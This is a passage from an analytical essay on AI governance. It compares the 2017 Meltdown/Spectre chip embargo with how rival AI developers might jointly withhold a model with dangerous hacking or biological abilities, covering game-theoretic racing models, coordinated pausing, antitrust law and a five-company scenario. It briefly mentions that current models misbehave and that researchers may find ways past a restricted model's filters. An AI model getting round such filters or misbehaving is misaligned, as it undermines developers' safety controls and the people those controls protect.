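The least careful company could end up setting the standard for the rest. Suppose a company has five rivals, each with an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The figures are illustrative, but they show how a clause meant for exceptional cases could apply quite often.

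OpenAI's conditions would prevent some of this, especially the duty to announce the change, because announcing it would invite criticism. No company is known to have invoked its clause. But even without invoking it, a company can respond to its rivals by setting its thresholds a little higher from the start or by deciding that a borderline model falls below them.

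## Would the hardware arrangement work for a dangerous AI capability?

Parts of the arrangement would probably work. Rival AI developers could warn each other privately, delay a release for a few weeks and use the time to protect the people most at risk. Delaying for many months would be much harder. The chipmakers kept selling their processors throughout the embargo, but AI developers would have to stop using or selling something valuable, and there might be no fix to wait for.

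### How the conditions compare

The table sets the conditions that helped the 2017 embargo last against those facing developers who want to hold back a dangerous capability.

| Condition | Meltdown and Spectre | A dangerous AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Shared exposure to the harm | All the main companies had vulnerable customers | Strong if a disaster would ruin the developers too, otherwise weak |
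| A fix that ends the need for secrecy | Mitigations that worked against any attacker | Software patches for a hacking ability; perhaps nothing for a biological one |
| An agreed end date | 9 January 2018 | No obvious date |
| Few parties | Three at first, dozens by the end | A handful of leaders, with others close behind |
| Visible defection | Everyone would see a publication | Everyone would see a release, but not secret training or internal use |
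| A neutral holder of the clock | Project Zero, which could publish without permission | Nobody yet has the power to make a company wait |
| Cost of waiting | Low, because sales continued | High, especially for the leader |

The chipmakers stayed silent mainly because early publication would have endangered their own customers. But an AI developer that releases a model with a dangerous hacking ability mostly endangers other people, such as patients at a hospital that has never bought anything from the developer. The developer may face lawsuits and new regulation, but it does not bear most of the damage.

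A disaster that ruined the developers themselves would be different. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can keep to a safer pace without a law or a contract. In between, both racing and the safer pace are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in the stag hunt.

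In the simplest version of this model, suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race but only 5% if they slow down to keep pace with safety. Slowing down is then better for both only if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 5% a year, which is the growth they would give up. A developer who puts the yearly risk at 1% will therefore disagree with one who puts it at 20% about whether to hold back at all. The chipmakers had no such disagreement, because Horn had sent them a working attack.

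A hold doesn't necessarily require a perfect repair. The chipmakers had only mitigations, but these protected a computer even against people who knew about the attacks. A filter that stops one model from answering dangerous requests, however, does nothing about a rival's model.

A defence ends the need for restraint only if it works whichever model the attacker uses. Such a defence is possible against hacking, because the developer can use its model to find flaws in important software and wait while the makers repair them, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. For a biological ability, the equivalent might be new medicines or tighter controls on materials, which could take years. If there is no such defence to wait for, any date set for ending the restraint is arbitrary.

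Five developers would be few enough to keep a secret. If each had the 0.5% monthly risk of a leak used earlier, they would have about an 84% chance of keeping it for seven months. But secrecy would not stop a sixth company from building the same capability.

Cheating would also be harder to detect. If a chipmaker had published early, its partners would have known within minutes. An AI developer could keep training a model, or use it internally, without anyone outside noticing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. The independent evaluators Anthropic has let into its offices are meant to solve this problem, and Amodei calls them the key step in verifying any promise about pace. They can reassure rivals only if the rivals trust them, and the reassurance is mutual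 only if every company hosts them.

The two cases also differ in how a deadline can be enforced. Project Zero's deadline was credible because the team could carry out its threat alone, by publishing. An outside evaluator of AI would instead need the power to stop a company from going ahead. The evaluator can tell the public about a breach, but only a contract or a law can oblige the company to wait.

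### Withholding information while selling the product

Unlike the chip companies, which withheld information that none of them wanted to publish yet, AI developers would be withholding a product that each of them wants to sell.

How much AI developers would lose depends on what they agree to hold back. Keeping quiet about how they produced a capability would lose them little, and it most resembles the hardware embargo. If they agreed not to sell a model, they would lose revenue, though customers would notice if a company broke its word. They may lose more by agreeing not to use the model internally, because they use their best models to build the next ones, and outsiders could not easily check whether they were complying. If they agreed not to train such a model at all, they would give up every use of it, and compliance would also be hard to verify.

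Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the effect of commercial competition. In Gan's model, three rival developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. Under a common limit on research, chosen to suit all three, they would take 69 months. The limit also reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Competition for the commercial prize accounts for 65% of the difference, averaged over two ways of dividing it up. The rest arises because each developer ignores the danger its speed creates for the others.

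These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and adjusts the strength of the contest until racing developers behave as assumed. If the risk from racing is 25%, the contest accounts for 44% of the difference. That is still a large share, and the contest had no real counterpart in 2017.

The contrast is smaller if developers hold back one ability instead of a whole model. They can keep selling their older models, as Anthropic did when it delayed training in November, or sell the new one with filters on its most dangerous uses. Customers in most fields would then lose little. But filters are imperfect, and a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot rely on them because users can remove the filters.

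Waiting also harms the public. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, a long hold on a generally useful model would lead to deaths that the model could have helped prevent. Holding back only its ability to break into computers would lead to far fewer.

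### Could rivals do it again?

The chip embargo shows that fierce competitors can cooperate at short notice, without a law, for months. Google even taught Microsoft a defence it could have kept to itself. AI developers also have some advantages the chipmakers lacked. They already know each other through the Frontier Model Forum, and many of their leaders say they want to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the four biggest developers all endorsing a slower pace within nine hours of one another on a Saturday in September.

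This is good evidence that developers could set up a private channel and warn each other quickly. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a loss. The chip companies were slow to work together even though they had their own customers to protect. Developers lose nothing by endorsing a slowdown until one of them has to delay a product. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no developer paused.

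Extra time may be useful even if, as sceptics can object, there is no patch to wait for. Amodei made a similar objection to the 2023 letter, because he thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, since current models misbehave in ways worth studying. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds, though Gan chose that rate to match another assumed target. But if nobody can say what work would make a particular ability safe, the developers would need a lasting restriction instead of an embargo, and they should not present it as a short delay.

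The company in the lead also gains by going ahead. Its investors expect growth, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%. A hold that stops only the leader lets everyone else catch up, whereas the leader keeps more of its advantage if all the developers stop together. This may be why Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same. Acting alone achieves much less. In Gan's model, when one developer slows to the agreed pace, its rivals slow only part of the way.

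Finally, outsiders can develop the same capability. The Graz team independently found a flaw the chipmakers were already keeping secret, but it reported privately and waited, whereas a company that has spent heavily on a model will want to sell it. Suppose three companies outside the agreement each have a 10% chance per month of releasing an equivalent model. The chance that none has done so is 73% after one month, 39% after three and 11% after seven. At these rates, a seven-month hold would very likely fail. A three-month hold would probably fail too, but it would still keep the capability off the market for about two months on average, which could be well worth having if defenders know how to use the time.

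### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a way for rival developers to hold back together. According to the summary in Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the scheme starts with tests of the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training and adjusting it, stops developing or deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.

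The other developers then receive notice that someone has found a dangerous capability. They pause work on their own similar models and publish nothing about the capability. During the pause, researchers analyse it and put safety precautions in place. Each developer resumes only when it has met certain safety thresholds, and the process starts again whenever another model fails.

Alaga and Schuett's scheme resembles an embargo in its private notice and ban on publishing, but it has no fixed end date because developers wait until a standard of safety is met. They describe four versions, which differ in what obliges a developer to stop.

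| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers, with a third party running the tests | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with one auditor, who tells all of them when any model fails | Somewhat easier to defend, but still risky |
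| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None for developers that are obeying the law |

Alaga and Schuett considered the scheme promising but acknowledged practical and legal obstacles, above all the risk of breaking antitrust law. Felstead (2026) argues that the commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties that make a pause more likely to hold are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove that competitors had made an illegal agreement. The voluntary version avoids this problem but gives each developer little reason to trust the others.

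The scheme also creates awkward incentives. A leader that expects a failed test to halt its business has a reason to test less rigorously. A company that is behind has a reason to want somebody's model to fail, since the pause stops its rivals too. An outside auditor would help with both problems. Defining "similar models" is a harder problem. If the failed model is far ahead, other developers may have nothing similar and give up nothing, but a broad definition could stop work unrelated to the danger.

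Later proposals move further from the embargo. In the essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. Amodei's plan of September 2026 would slow development all the time, without waiting for a failed test. Companies would first admit evaluators, then companies in democracies would agree on limits, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He allows that the steps might come in a different order.

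By November, Amodei wanted legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, alongside risk assessments, testing and evaluators. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it might make sense to regulate domestically before reaching an international agreement. It proposes controlling when developers can build models above a specified level of capability. Gan's analysis supports some kind of common limit. The White House Accord sets none, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

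Coordinated pausing begins only after somebody has built the dangerous model, when the developer has already spent the money and the model can be stolen. Continuous limits address this weakness, but they lack two features that made the chip embargo easy to accept. The chipmakers were responding to one proven danger, and they knew when their obligation would end.

### Antitrust law and governments

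US courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose, and may not accept safety as a defence. The chip embargo carried less of this risk because nobody withheld a product. TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026) reports that four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow down. AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many would welcome official guidance on what companies may do.

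A government could make a pause compulsory, which would solve the antitrust problem and bind companies that would never have joined voluntarily. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools for slowing down, which they said did not yet exist. But a government's authority stops at its borders. It may also want a hacking ability for its own spies, which is one reason to involve it through a civilian safety body.

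### Why reporting AI flaws is different

Several proposals adapt coordinated vulnerability disclosure to AI, but they cover flaws in models already in use. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020), Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, some of whom worked at CERT/CC, asked what would happen if machine learning flaws were listed in the public CVE catalogue. They hoped this would help academic researchers, who know about many such flaws, reach the people who run the affected systems.

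Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose a separate system. Each developer would publish its model's purpose and limits. A flaw would be any unexpected behaviour outside that description, and an independent panel would settle disputes. They wanted a new system partly because a single wrong answer proves little about a model expected to make some mistakes. Repairs are also less clear-cut than in ordinary software. The developer may have to retrain the model, change its design or redefine its purpose, and outsiders often can't tell which version they are using.

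Like the embargo, these schemes use private reports and allow time for repair, but they do not require anyone to hold back a capability. A dangerous capability may not count as a flaw, since a model built to find security holes is working as intended if it is very good at finding them. Flaw reports would still help during a hold, for example when a researcher finds a way past the filters on a restricted model.

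### Five developers and one dangerous model

Suppose five companies, A to E, build the most advanced models. A finds in testing that its new model can break into widely used computer systems far better than anything on sale. B will have a similar model in two months, and C, D and E in six. E normally publishes its models' weights. A tells the others what it found, and all five agree to follow the rules of a hardware embargo.

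**Who is told?** In an embargo, the people who can help with the repair hear first. Here, those people are the makers of the vulnerable software, and A can tell them about the flaws its model has found. The embargo's rule doesn't work for B, C, D and E, the rivals whose restraint A needs, because they can't repair that software. A has to tell them only because they could build the same ability, and the news may encourage them to try. A could reduce that risk by giving them a test and the score at which to stop, without explaining how it trained the model. If the ability were biological, A would have to be careful even with the people working on defences, since a detailed report might itself be dangerous.

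**Who sets the date?** Nobody here can set the date as Project Zero could. If A decides, it may pick a date that suits its product launch. If the five companies vote, their interests conflict. In a 90-day hold, A would lose about three months of sales, B would lose one month, and the others would lose nothing. C, D and E would do better with a six-month hold because they would have caught up by then, and they could outvote A and B. An outside evaluator could choose more fairly, but only if all five companies had signed a contract in advance to accept its decision.

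The automatic deadline also fails, because its expiry may give attackers a tool, whereas the expiry of Project Zero's deadline gives the public a warning. The five companies would do better to set a date for reviewing the evidence and continue the hold until the evaluator is satisfied. They would also need to limit extensions, or the companies that are behind could ask for them indefinitely.

An embargo ends when the fixes are ready. That rule would work fairly well for a hacking ability if the companies defined "ready" narrowly, perhaps as the repair of the most serious flaws in a list of essential programs. Waiting for every repair could take years, judging by the backlog of flaws that Anthropic has reported. For a biological ability, the rule may not set an end point. A, B, C and D could sell their models with filters, but E could not safely publish its weights in the usual way. E would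 have to change its business permanently, which is far more than any chipmaker agreed to in 2017.

**What happens after a leak?** When a working attack appeared in January 2018, Google ended the embargo and the companies published details of the flaws. It would be disastrous if the five developers responded to a leak by releasing the model. If a newspaper reports that A has such a model, the hold can continue because the report doesn't give readers the capability, although more companies may then try to copy it. If a thief steals A's weights, A should immediately report every unrepaired flaw to the software makers and warn the public, while the other four continue to withhold their models.

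The hold loses most of its purpose if a sixth company starts selling an equivalent model to the public. The five could then release theirs with safeguards, giving defenders priority. They should first have the evaluator confirm that the sixth model is equivalent, because each of them would profit from believing it is.

The embargo's usual penalty is also weak here. The Linux developers exclude anyone who breaks secrecy from future cases. If E broke the agreement, the others could stop warning it about dangerous capabilities, but E could run its own tests and would lose little. A would lose even less, because the leader is usually the first to discover a dangerous capability and doesn't depend on the others for warnings. The five would need a financial penalty, such as a deposit held by the evaluator, that is large compared with several months' sales of the best model on the market.
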